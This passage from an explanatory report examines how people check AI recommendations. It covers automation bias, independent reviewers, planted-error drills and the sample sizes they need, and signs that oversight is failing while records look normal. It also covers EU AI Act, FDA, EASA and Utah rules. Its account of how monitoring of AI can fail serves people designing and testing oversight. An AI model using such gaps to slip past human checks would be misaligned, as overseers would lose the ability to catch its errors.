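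Hospitals sometimes have two readers judge an image separately and ask a third person to settle disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, notes that this can correct an AI's error only if the human readers do not make the same one. If they do, there is no disagreement to settle. A second reviewer should therefore not see the first verdict and should use different evidence where possible. How much the second reviewer adds depends on how often the two fail together, which the next section calculates.

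Extra machine reviewers cost less than people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that criticised everything would have scored well. But the results suggest that different models can catch some of the errors that others miss, though they may all be weak at noticing missing information.

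### Fewer cases, shorter sessions and unaided practice

People need enough time to check an AI's work properly. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The doctors in Everett's study spent more than ten minutes on each case, though their task was much harder.

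A company can cap the number of cases a person reviews per hour. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also watching for warning signs, such as review times falling while approval rates stay the same. They recommend mandatory breaks and rotation between tasks as well. Breaks counter only the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring, which is probably a minor problem for this kind of check, but a cap directly reduces the work one person can do.

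Regular practice without the machine is meant to preserve skill. Airline pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely. However, the Polish endoscopists' unaided detection fell even though they still worked without AI on some days, and the decline may have had other causes. Unaided practice can also harm patients when the machine is useful. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with AI, so practicing without it would mean missing polyps in some patients.

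### Four ways to divide the work

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) compares four ways for engineers and an AI to share a hazard analysis, the search for everything that could go wrong with a product. Siddique compares them by the share of real hazards that the final analysis includes. In the model, the engineer alone finds 85 per cent and the AI alone 65 per cent. All the numbers in the model are assumptions, which Siddique calls illustrative and not based on measurements of safety engineering.

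| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found, according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | An engineer does the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | An engineer does the analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

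The first arrangement is closest to a person who confirms a machine's recommendation. Siddique assumes that the AI's draft narrows the range of hazards the engineer considers to 80 per cent, that only 30 per cent of the effort goes into looking beyond the draft, that the engineer keeps 70 per cent of findings the AI did not make, and that managers cut the available time to 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these leave the engineer with about 10 per cent of their normal ability to find what the AI missed:

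0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.85 = 0.68

The 10 per cent figure looks too pessimistic. In the 2004 mammography experiment, readers found 54 per cent of the cancers that the tool had not marked when they worked without it, and 33 per cent when they worked with it, so they kept about 60 per cent of their ability to find them. With that figure, the formula gives 83 per cent, almost as good as the engineer alone. But a hazard analysis is more open-ended than reading a mammogram, so the loss could be larger.

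The comparison with independent analysis is also uneven because it compares three engineers with one. With one engineer in each arrangement, the formulas give 84 per cent for independent analysis and 68 per cent for serial dependency. With three in each, they give 88 and 73 per cent. Independent analysis gives the higher figure both times, but one engineer and an AI working separately do no better than the engineer alone, because Siddique assumes they share some blind spots.

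The 90 per cent for the last arrangement depends on the engineer having enough time. If a tight schedule reduces the engineer's own findings by 15 per cent, the result falls to 81 per cent, less than the engineer would find working alone without time pressure. Siddique also says that serial dependency would match the engineer if the AI found 74 per cent of hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84 per cent. The model is useful for identifying which quantities matter, but not for estimating how large they are at a particular company.

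### What happens if nobody answers

The default determines what happens to a recommendation when the operator is absent or late. Suppose the operator of the invented plant doesn't review one in ten recommendations in time, and fails to recognise one in ten of the hazardous ones they do review. If recommendations take effect unless the operator rejects them, 19 per cent of the hazardous ones get through: 10 per cent not reviewed in time and 9 per cent reviewed but not recognised. If recommendations take effect only when the operator approves them, just the 9 per cent get through, and the risk reduction factor rises from about 5 to 11 with the same operator.

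At the plant, this would cause about 2,000 harmless recommendations a year to lapse or wait. Blocking is the wrong default where waiting is dangerous. A drug pump might instead keep to a rate that a doctor has already approved and call a second nurse. A proposal should also expire when the readings behind it become too old, because conditions in the plant may have changed by the time someone approves it.

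A safe default protects against an absent operator but not an inattentive one. It may even make inattention worse if production stops until somebody clicks, because approving everything is then the fastest way to clear the queue.

### The best-supported remedies and what they cost

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help people catch wrong advice. It omits safe defaults because their benefit follows from simple arithmetic wherever the blocked state really is safe.

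| Rank | Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case-by-case warnings from other models | One randomised trial with planted errors found better reasoning | False reassurance when the models share an error |
| 2 | First judgement before the advice | Small or uncertain gains in direct trials | Most of the time the advice would have saved |
| 3 | Planted errors | Good evidence from visual search, little from machine advice | Needless objections |
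| 4 | Separate evidence | Sound reasoning and expert estimates | Extra instruments and time |
| 5 | Limits on volume and time | Laboratory studies of long watches | More staff |
| 6 | Unaided practice | Indirect and mixed | Worse results during practice |
| 7 | Second reviewer | Often little gain unless the reviewers work independently | Up to twice the labour |
| 8 | Explanations | Many trials, but some formats increase acceptance of wrong advice | Reading time |
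| 9 | Required reasons | Trials of similar prompts found no clear benefit | Time and irritation |

Most of these remedies reduce the time that the model saves. Suppose the plant's operator needs six minutes to work out a valve setting and one minute to approve the model's. For 20,000 settings a year, that is 2,000 hours of work without the model and about 330 with it. If the operator had to work out every setting before seeing the model's, the total would be more than 2,300 hours, and the plant would spend less on labour without the model.

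The company could require a first judgement only for the tenth of settings that could do the most harm. The total would then be about 530 hours, and the plant would keep nearly 90 per cent of its savings. But somebody would have to know beforehand which settings are dangerous, and a hazardous recommendation outside that tenth would get only the one-minute check.

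## How can the credit for one system be calculated and tested?

After choosing a design for the human check, a company has to calculate the credit for it and show that the figure holds for its own model and staff. The calculation is short enough to show in full with an invented example, but testing the result is harder.

### An invented reactor

At a hypothetical chemical site, a model recommends how fast to feed raw material into a reactor, and an operator approves or rejects each recommendation. The model makes 1,000 recommendations a year. One in 500 is hazardous, so the operator faces two demands a year. If the engineers claim the customary risk reduction factor of 10, they expect 0.2 harmful events a year, or one every five years.

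Now suppose that 60 per cent of the hazardous recommendations are obvious, such as a feed rate with a misplaced decimal point, and that the operator misses 5 per cent of these. The other 40 per cent are plausible, such as a rate that would suit a purer grade of raw material, and the operator misses 60 per cent of them. The average miss rate is:

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.03 + 0.24 = 0.27

The true factor is therefore 3.7, and the expected rate of harmful events at the site is 0.54 a year, or one every 22 months. Plausible errors make up 89 per cent of those the operator misses, so training the operator never to miss an obvious error would lower the miss rate only from 0.27 to 0.24.

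The mix of errors matters as much as the operator's skill. If only a tenth of the errors were plausible, the same operator would miss 10.5 per cent of all errors, which would nearly justify the factor of 10. Strigini and colleagues' invented mammography figures show the same effect: the readers' miss rate rises from 18.9 to 23.5 per cent when the share of difficult cancers doubles from a tenth to a fifth. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to test each class of case separately and weight the results by how often each class occurs in use. The reactor's engineers would struggle to estimate those weights, because they would have only two hazardous errors a year to classify.

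### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose the company adds a second operator with the same miss rates, who reviews each recommendation without seeing the first operator's verdict. Multiplying the averages gives 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.073. That would be a factor of nearly 14, but it is wrong even if the two operators' mistakes are independent within each class:

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.0015 + 0.144 = 0.146

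The two operators together reduce harmful events by a factor of only 6.9, and the site still has one about every three and a half years. The second operator misses 54 per cent of the errors that reach them, probably because an error that gets past the first operator is a plausible one. Adding the second operator therefore reduces harmful events by a further factor of 1.9.

Even 0.146 is optimistic if some plausible errors are harder to catch than others. If each operator misses 30 per cent of the easier half and 90 per cent of the harder half, each still misses 60 per cent of plausible errors on average, but the pair's overall miss rate rises to 0.18.

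The company could do better with a second reviewer who has different weaknesses. A chemist who tests the raw material might miss 30 per cent of each kind of error, slightly more than the operator's average of 27 per cent. Together they would miss only 0.27 × 0.3, or 8.1 per cent, which reduces undetected errors by a factor of 12. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies the same principle to a person who finds 80 per cent of laboratory hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, together they overlook 6 per cent of the hazards. If the assistant finds only hazards that the person would also have found, they overlook 20 per cent.

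### Adding an automatic trip

The reactor could also have an automatic trip that stops the feed when the temperature gets too high. We assume that the trip has its own sensor and a PFD of 0.01, and that it can stop every kind of hazardous event that a bad feed rate can cause.

| Barriers | Harmful events a year | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 months |
| One operator | 0.54 | 22 months |
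| Two similar operators | 0.29 | 3.4 years |
| Trip only | 0.02 | 50 years |
| One operator and the trip | 0.0054 | 185 years |
| Two similar operators and the trip | 0.0029 | 344 years |

The trip provides most of the risk reduction. With one operator and no trip, an accident would occur every 22 months, compared with every 50 years with the trip and no operator.

The operator's small factor can still decide whether the site meets its target. If the company will tolerate one accident in 100 years, the accident rate with the trip alone is twice the target. An operator who misses fewer than half of the hazardous recommendations brings the rate below the target. The operator also keeps demands on the trip below one a year, the highest rate at which IEC 61508 uses PFD.

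The most doubtful assumption is that the trip covers every hazard. Suppose that a tenth of the hazardous recommendations, all of them plausible, would release a toxic gas without raising the temperature. The trip cannot respond to these, so the only barrier is the operator, who misses 60 per cent of them. These recommendations alone would cause 0.12 harmful events a year, and the average time between accidents would fall from 185 years to eight.

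### How many trials a claim needs

Bridges and colleagues rank the kinds of support for a figure for an operator's response, from weakest to strongest: expert judgement, general industry data, a prediction from a formula, and data from the site itself. The reactor's real errors would supply site data too slowly, because 29 demands would take more than 14 years. The company therefore has to plant errors, as some companies already do to counter inattention.

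If the operator misses a share *p* of hazardous recommendations, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a miss rate below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that an operator who misses one in ten would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time. That operator's chance of passing is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2 per cent, with 28 trials and 4.7 per cent with 29, so the test needs 29 trials. For a miss rate of 0.01, it needs 299 trials, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 per cent. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) approximates the upper limit on the failure rate as 3 divided by *n* after *n* trials without a failure.

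If the operator misses one error, the test has to be longer. The chance of missing at most one in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and this must again be no more than 5 per cent.

| Claim | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 0.5 (factor of 2) | 5 | 8 |
| Miss rate below 0.1 (factor of 10) | 29 | 46 |
| Miss rate below 0.01 (factor of 100) | 299 | 473 |

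One miss in 29 trials supports only a miss rate below about 15 per cent, or a factor of 6.5.

A short test also fails many good operators. Someone who misses 5 per cent of errors, and so has a true factor of 20, has only a 23 per cent chance of getting through 29 trials without a miss. Repeating the test until the operator passes, as the company may be tempted to do, makes a pass weaker evidence. An operator who misses exactly one error in ten has about a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, but would more likely than not pass at least once in 15 attempts.

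Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out a fairer rule for testing the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that the software would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, its developers had to run about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. If it failed on the 1,000th, they would have to fix the fault and then run about 5,600 more without a failure, because an early failure suggests that the software as a whole is less reliable. If it failed on the last demand of the original test, about 2,000 more would be enough. On the same principle, an operator who misses the tenth of 29 planted errors should have to catch 36 more in a row, for a total of 46 planted errors.

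The rule assumes that the repair does not make the software worse and that the trials are independent. Independence is easier to justify for software than for a person. An operator who has just caught a planted error will look harder at the next recommendation, so 29 errors planted in one afternoon provide less evidence than 29 spread over a year.

The credit also depends on which trials the engineers combine. In the alarm drills that Bridges and colleagues describe, the companies claimed a PFD of 0.1 for each response after testing it only 5 to 12 times without a failure. Five such trials support only a PFD below 0.45, and 12 support one below 0.22. All 98 trials together support one below 0.03, or 0.06 after doubling to allow for stress. The claim therefore depends on the companies' argument that the responses were similar enough to pool. Pooling may be reasonable for written alarm procedures,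 but it would be a mistake for the reactor, where the operator misses plausible errors 12 times as often as obvious ones.

A modest claim is much easier to test. The reactor's operator needs only a factor of 2 alongside the trip. If the company plants 30 errors in the right mix and accepts up to 10 misses, an operator who misses half of all errors will pass just under 5 per cent of the time. The actual operator, who misses 27 per cent, will pass more than 80 per cent of the time.

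### Why drills flatter the result

All these sample sizes assume that the planted errors resemble the real ones and that people respond to both in the same way. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist on the first condition even for software. Test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use, not just a similar one. They give the example of a program whose test records never include its maintenance mode. If an input in the new application switches that mode on, the program will fail in a way the records gave no reason to expect.

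People who know they are in a drill expect errors. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed 2.5 times as many cancers during routine work as in a session they knew to be a test. If the same ratio held at the reactor, the operator's miss rate in drills would have to be below 4 per cent to support a claim that it is below 10 per cent at work. Showing this takes 74 trials without a miss instead of 29. The ratio comes from one hospital and a few dozen cancers, so it is only a rough guide to the correction needed.

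A company can avoid much of this bias by hiding the test in ordinary work. Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious names and records, and did not tell a radiologist that a case was planted until he or she tried to file an abnormal report on it. They suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine quality checks. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, American regulators already require something similar of clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

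Planting 29 hidden errors a year at the reactor still changes the job, by raising the share of hazardous recommendations from one in 500 to about one in 33. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), so a company that plants them for one year to earn the credit and then stops can no longer rely on the miss rate it measured.

Planted errors also tend to be too easy to find. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared four years of results for about 1.2 million planted X-ray images at a European airport with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real weapons and other banned items through. Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items, which reduces the number getting through by a factor of about 4.8. Their detection rate for planted images was higher and rose over the four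 years to around 90 per cent, which would suggest a factor of 10.

Several things could explain the gap. Screeners at one airport had judged about a third of such images unrealistic, and staff may learn to recognise images that they see repeatedly. Even so, screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items, so the scores can show which screeners need training, but an engineer cannot use them directly as a miss rate.

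A covert test isn't conclusive either, because its result depends on what the testers choose to smuggle. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that one of the two American offices running such tests chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement, and so had limited assurance that it was testing the most likely threats. *Covert Testing*, a description of the American programme, adds that testers have to devise harder tests once officers consistently spot the current ones. Litvak acknowledges a similar gap in the experiment with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, since nobody knows how those errors compare with the ones in real papers.

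The reactor's engineers could plant wrong recommendations that the model really made and somebody approved. Evans and colleagues did this in part, by including mammograms that an earlier reader had cleared although the cancer was visible in hindsight. Someone has already missed these errors, so they will be harder to catch than average, and the engineers would have to count them in the plausible class when they weight the results.

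A realistic test should also continue after the operator clicks "reject", because rejecting a bad feed rate does not prevent harm if the old rate has also become dangerous by then. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists three things that human oversight depends on: whether the errors are detectable, whether the person can identify them, and whether the available intervention works.

### What to record in operation

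The company needs to know whether the credit is still valid a year later. Three records can help, but each can look normal while the check is failing.

**The catch rate on planted errors** is the most direct record, but the airport's experience shows that it can rise because people have learned to recognise the planted errors. It is also a slow way to detect a decline when the claim is ambitious. Suppose a site claims a factor of 10, plants 30 errors a year and investigates if people miss six or more. If the miss rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, the site has only a 57 per cent chance of detecting the change from a year's results. In a year when nothing has changed, it has a 7 per cent chance of a false alarm.

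The team's overall rate can also hide one weak reviewer. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 planted images per screener before even 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. If five operators share 30 planted errors a year, each sees only six, which is far too few to rank them.

**Time per decision** can show that people have stopped checking. If the median falls from 60 seconds to five, nobody is comparing the feed rate with the laboratory results. But a fall can also mean that the operator has become quicker, and a steady 60 seconds proves little because the operator may be on the telephone with the screen open. A record of what the operator looked at is more informative. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed financial drafts that sometimes contained one wrong figure. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where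 it looked up a line that exposed the error, and missed it only when it had not looked up such a line. People are less consistent, but a site can easily log whether the operator opened the laboratory results.

**The override rate** is the share of recommendations that people reject. A fall may mean that the operator has begun to approve everything, or that the model has improved. The rate is also a poor measure of how often the operator catches rare hazards. Suppose the reactor's operator rejects 3 per cent of the 998 harmless recommendations each year and catches 73 per cent of the two hazardous ones. The override rate is 3.1 per cent, and would fall only to 3.0 per cent if the operator stopped catching hazardous recommendations altogether.

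*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals as well. An audit of 100 approvals a year at the reactor would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including a hazardous one, since the operator lets through about one every two years. The audit is still useful because it shows whether the operator had grounds for approving. The same work warns that overriding the system must not harm an operator's career. If managers judge operators by output, the records may show fast, confident agreement because disagreeing counts against them.

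### When to withdraw the credit

A test result applies only to the model, staff and working conditions tested. Tan makes this point about statistical guarantees for AI output, which hold only for the configuration the developers tested. The human check has more parts that can change, and the company should decide in advance which changes suspend the credit.

A model update should always do so. Suppose a new version of the reactor's model makes no obvious errors and just as many plausible ones as before. Hazardous recommendations fall from 2 to 0.8 a year, but the operator misses 60 per cent of them, so the factor drops from 3.7 to 1.7, below the factor of 2 in the safety case. If the company kept using the old set of planted errors, in which 60 per cent are obvious, the catch rate would stay at 73 per cent and the test would not show the drop.

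The site is still safer on paper, because 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.01 gives one accident in about 208 years. But the engineers have to show that the new model makes fewer hazardous errors. By the same arithmetic as before, they need about 3,700 recommendations without a hazardous one to support a rate below 0.8 in 1,000. Collecting those would take nearly four years, unless the company can run the model on records of past batches. Until they have that evidence, a cautious safety case combines the old error rate with the new miss rate, which gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or one accident in 83 years. That misses the target of one in 100 years.

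New operators should be tested before they review recommendations alone. Bridges and colleagues require training for every operator who might have to respond to an alarm, including those who cover for illness and holidays. In their formula for predicting alarm response, too little experience for the task multiplies the error rate by 10, and a 60-hour working week multiplies it by 5. The factor of 2 at the reactor allows for some turnover. If four operators shared the work equally and one were replaced by a newcomer who missed everything, the average miss rate would be 45 per cent, still just below the limit. With two such newcomers, it would be 64 per cent.

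A new screen layout, a heavier workload or a new raw material should trigger at least a partial retest. So should a real hazardous recommendation that somebody approved, even if the trip stopped the feed and nobody was hurt. While the credit is suspended, the engineers should recalculate the risk with a factor of 1 for the operator. At the reactor, this gives one accident in 50 years, so the company would have to add another barrier or go back to setting the feed rate without the model.

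## What do laws and regulators require of the human check?

The reactor's engineers test their operator because their safety case depends on the result. Regulators seldom require such a test. Some rules ease the requirements on a system because it only advises, while others set conditions for the person who checks it.

### The AI Act's exemption for minor roles

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, hiring, credit scoring, policing and parts of critical infrastructure.

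Under the EU AI Act, keeping a person in charge does not by itself stop a system from being classified as high-risk. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company cannot also use that oversight as a reason to call its system low-risk, according to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

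The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also have one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by level of education
- improving the result of work a person has finished, for instance by pointing out inconsistencies
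- looking for patterns in past decisions, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading
- preparing for a decision, for instance by finding the relevant laws and court cases.

Few advisory systems qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks. On the Commission's reading, it excludes any system that recommends a decision or assesses the individual case. Software that finds the relevant law for a benefits officer is exempt, but software that recommends refusing a particular claim is not, even if the officer always makes the final decision. The experiments on wrong advice support this narrow reading, because the recommendations changed what people decided.

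The exemption also never applies to profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. A provider cannot qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the EU's legislators refused, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

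The exemption applies only to systems on the Annex III list. A tool that marks tumours on scans is a medical device in Europe, and will usually be high-risk even if its developer calls it advisory.

The definition of "safety component" is important for industrial software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed it in July. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Software meant only to assist users or optimise performance does not meet the first test but can still meet the second.

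Suppose a model advises the controllers of a gas network on pressure settings. It is meant to save energy, but a bad setting could burst a pipe. The developer might argue that a malfunction endangers nobody because a controller reviews every setting. That argument assumes the controller catches the bad ones, which a safety case would have to demonstrate. The invented reactor may fall outside the high-risk rules, unless its model belongs to a regulated product, because the infrastructure entry in Annex III covers digital infrastructure, road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heat and electricity, but not chemical production.

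### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software falls under an exemption that Congress created in 2016. The agency's current reading of the exemption is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had itself replaced one from 2022, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

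1. It does not process medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

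The first criterion rules out the mammography and colonoscopy tools described earlier. The fourth concerns the human check. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language what data the software needs, how it reaches its recommendations and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out when a patient's data are missing or corrupted.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. The law firm Covington complained in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency had not said when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA's examples clarify this a little. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can avoid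 device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

The test is weak because it requires only that a clinician *could* review the recommendation. The students in the 1999 flight experiment could have checked the gauges, but mostly followed the wrong instructions. The FDA says a developer may need to run usability tests "in some cases", but the developer does not have to measure how many errors clinicians catch. "Independently" also has a weaker meaning here than it has for protection layers, because a doctor can review the software's reasoning against the same faulty patient record that caused the software's error.

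The third criterion could encourage a worse design. The FDA treats a list of options as support for a decision but normally treats one specific answer as a directive, although it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. Yet a list of five possibilities seemed to make the American radiologists described earlier accept more wrong diagnoses. Software that reads scans is not exempt, but developers of other software have reason to test their lists for the same effect.

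McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the January changes as letting more products reach the market without prior FDA review. For those products, safety depends more on the clinician's check.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the conditions for human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

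- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

The duty on automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy, since students in the flight experiment still followed many wrong instructions after learning about the errors the bias causes. A provider could plausibly meet the duty with a page in the manual and a training session, and leave the miss rate almost unchanged.

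The power to override helps only if the person recognises the error and feels free to object. Deployers must therefore choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, a compliance guide, argues that overseers lack real authority if a manager reviews each override as an exception. An operator whose objections are nearly always mistaken, like the one at the invented plant, is likely to face such reviews.

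The strictest condition applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The checks must be separate because a second reviewer who knows the first verdict tends to trust it. Even then, both reviewers may make the same mistake because they are looking at the same blurred photograph of two men who resemble each other. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches, two independent reviewers would let through 1 per cent, but two reviewers with high dependence under the THERP formulas would let through 5.5 per cent.

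The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match can do some of its worst harm in these areas because it may lead to an arrest.

### When the duties start, and the missing standards

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Machinery is now handled separately. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and these requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

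Many systems will have longer to comply. According to Cooley, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hospital could therefore use an advisory system for years without the provider ever having to satisfy Article 14. For machine learning, much will depend on whether retraining counts as a significant change, because retraining can alter which errors people have to catch.

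The EU postponed the dates partly because the supporting standards were late. Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

The planned standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, contains requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. BSI, the British standards body, released the draft for comment on 30 July 2026 (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft could now move quickly, because the European standards bodies agreed in October 2025 to let such drafts skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well, according to the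 European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105, which ISO/IEC (2025) published as a draft in November 2025. The German comment period closed on 16 February 2026. The draft gives guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems, but engineers who need requirements for AI in safety functions will still need TS 22440, which is unfinished.

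### Aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical sites

The AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly, through the aviation rules that the Commission adopts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its own scale in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The scale builds on the same four stages as the Parasuraman model described earlier.

| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
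|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person decide | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the person when needed | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Advice and confirmation belong at level 1, and override at level 2B or above. The scale is clearer than "human in the loop", a phrase people use for almost any of these levels. But authority does not make the human check reliable, since a pilot with full authority can still shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message.

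The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out a similar scale in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023). The lowest level of AI use covers guidance that would not affect a plant's safety or control. At the next level, AI makes recommendations that could affect them, and a person vets the recommendations and carries them out. The commission expects that greater autonomy may call for closer scrutiny. Because this is a planning document, it doesn't specify how much credit a plant can claim for the vetting.

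Britain's HSE, which regulates chemical sites, expects companies to assess the risk of any AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Its general position on AI gives no special figure for an operator who checks advice. A site that wants one has to use the alarm rules, which are difficult to apply to a recommendation.

### Utah's shrinking check

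Utah is testing a human check that shrinks as experience accumulates. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews them after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

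Only the first stage is advisory. From the 101st patient on, the doctor can correct a bad prescription only after it has been issued. That is easier to accept for acne than for most conditions, and the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

The number of prescriptions reviewed is small for judging the AI. If one prescription in 500 were harmful, there would be an 18 per cent chance of seeing one among the first 100 patients. If doctors reviewed 500 prescriptions and found no harmful ones, and would have noticed any that were there, Nolla could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.6 per cent were harmful. If doctors noticed only half of the harmful ones, that limit would double to 1.2 per cent. The doctors' miss rate therefore still matters after they have stopped approving prescriptions, because it affects what Nolla can conclude about the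 AI from their reviews.

### Can a duty to check make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can use a person's presence to justify an algorithm that nobody would accept by itself. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate systems more and so catch fewer of their failures, and that Article 14 of the Act offers no solution.

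Green also objects that oversight rules shift responsibility from the people who built or bought the system to the person overseeing it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a hospital gives a pharmacist 15 seconds to check each dose and a wrong one gets through. The pharmacist signed the form, but there may be no record of the decision to allow 15 seconds.

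Defenders of the AI Act can reply that Article 14 comes on top of other duties. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these duties, which include risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness. A provider cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate system merely because someone will check its output. This answers part of Green's objection. But deciding whether a system is accurate enough takes judgement, and a regulator who believes that people catch most errors will probably tolerate more errors from the system.

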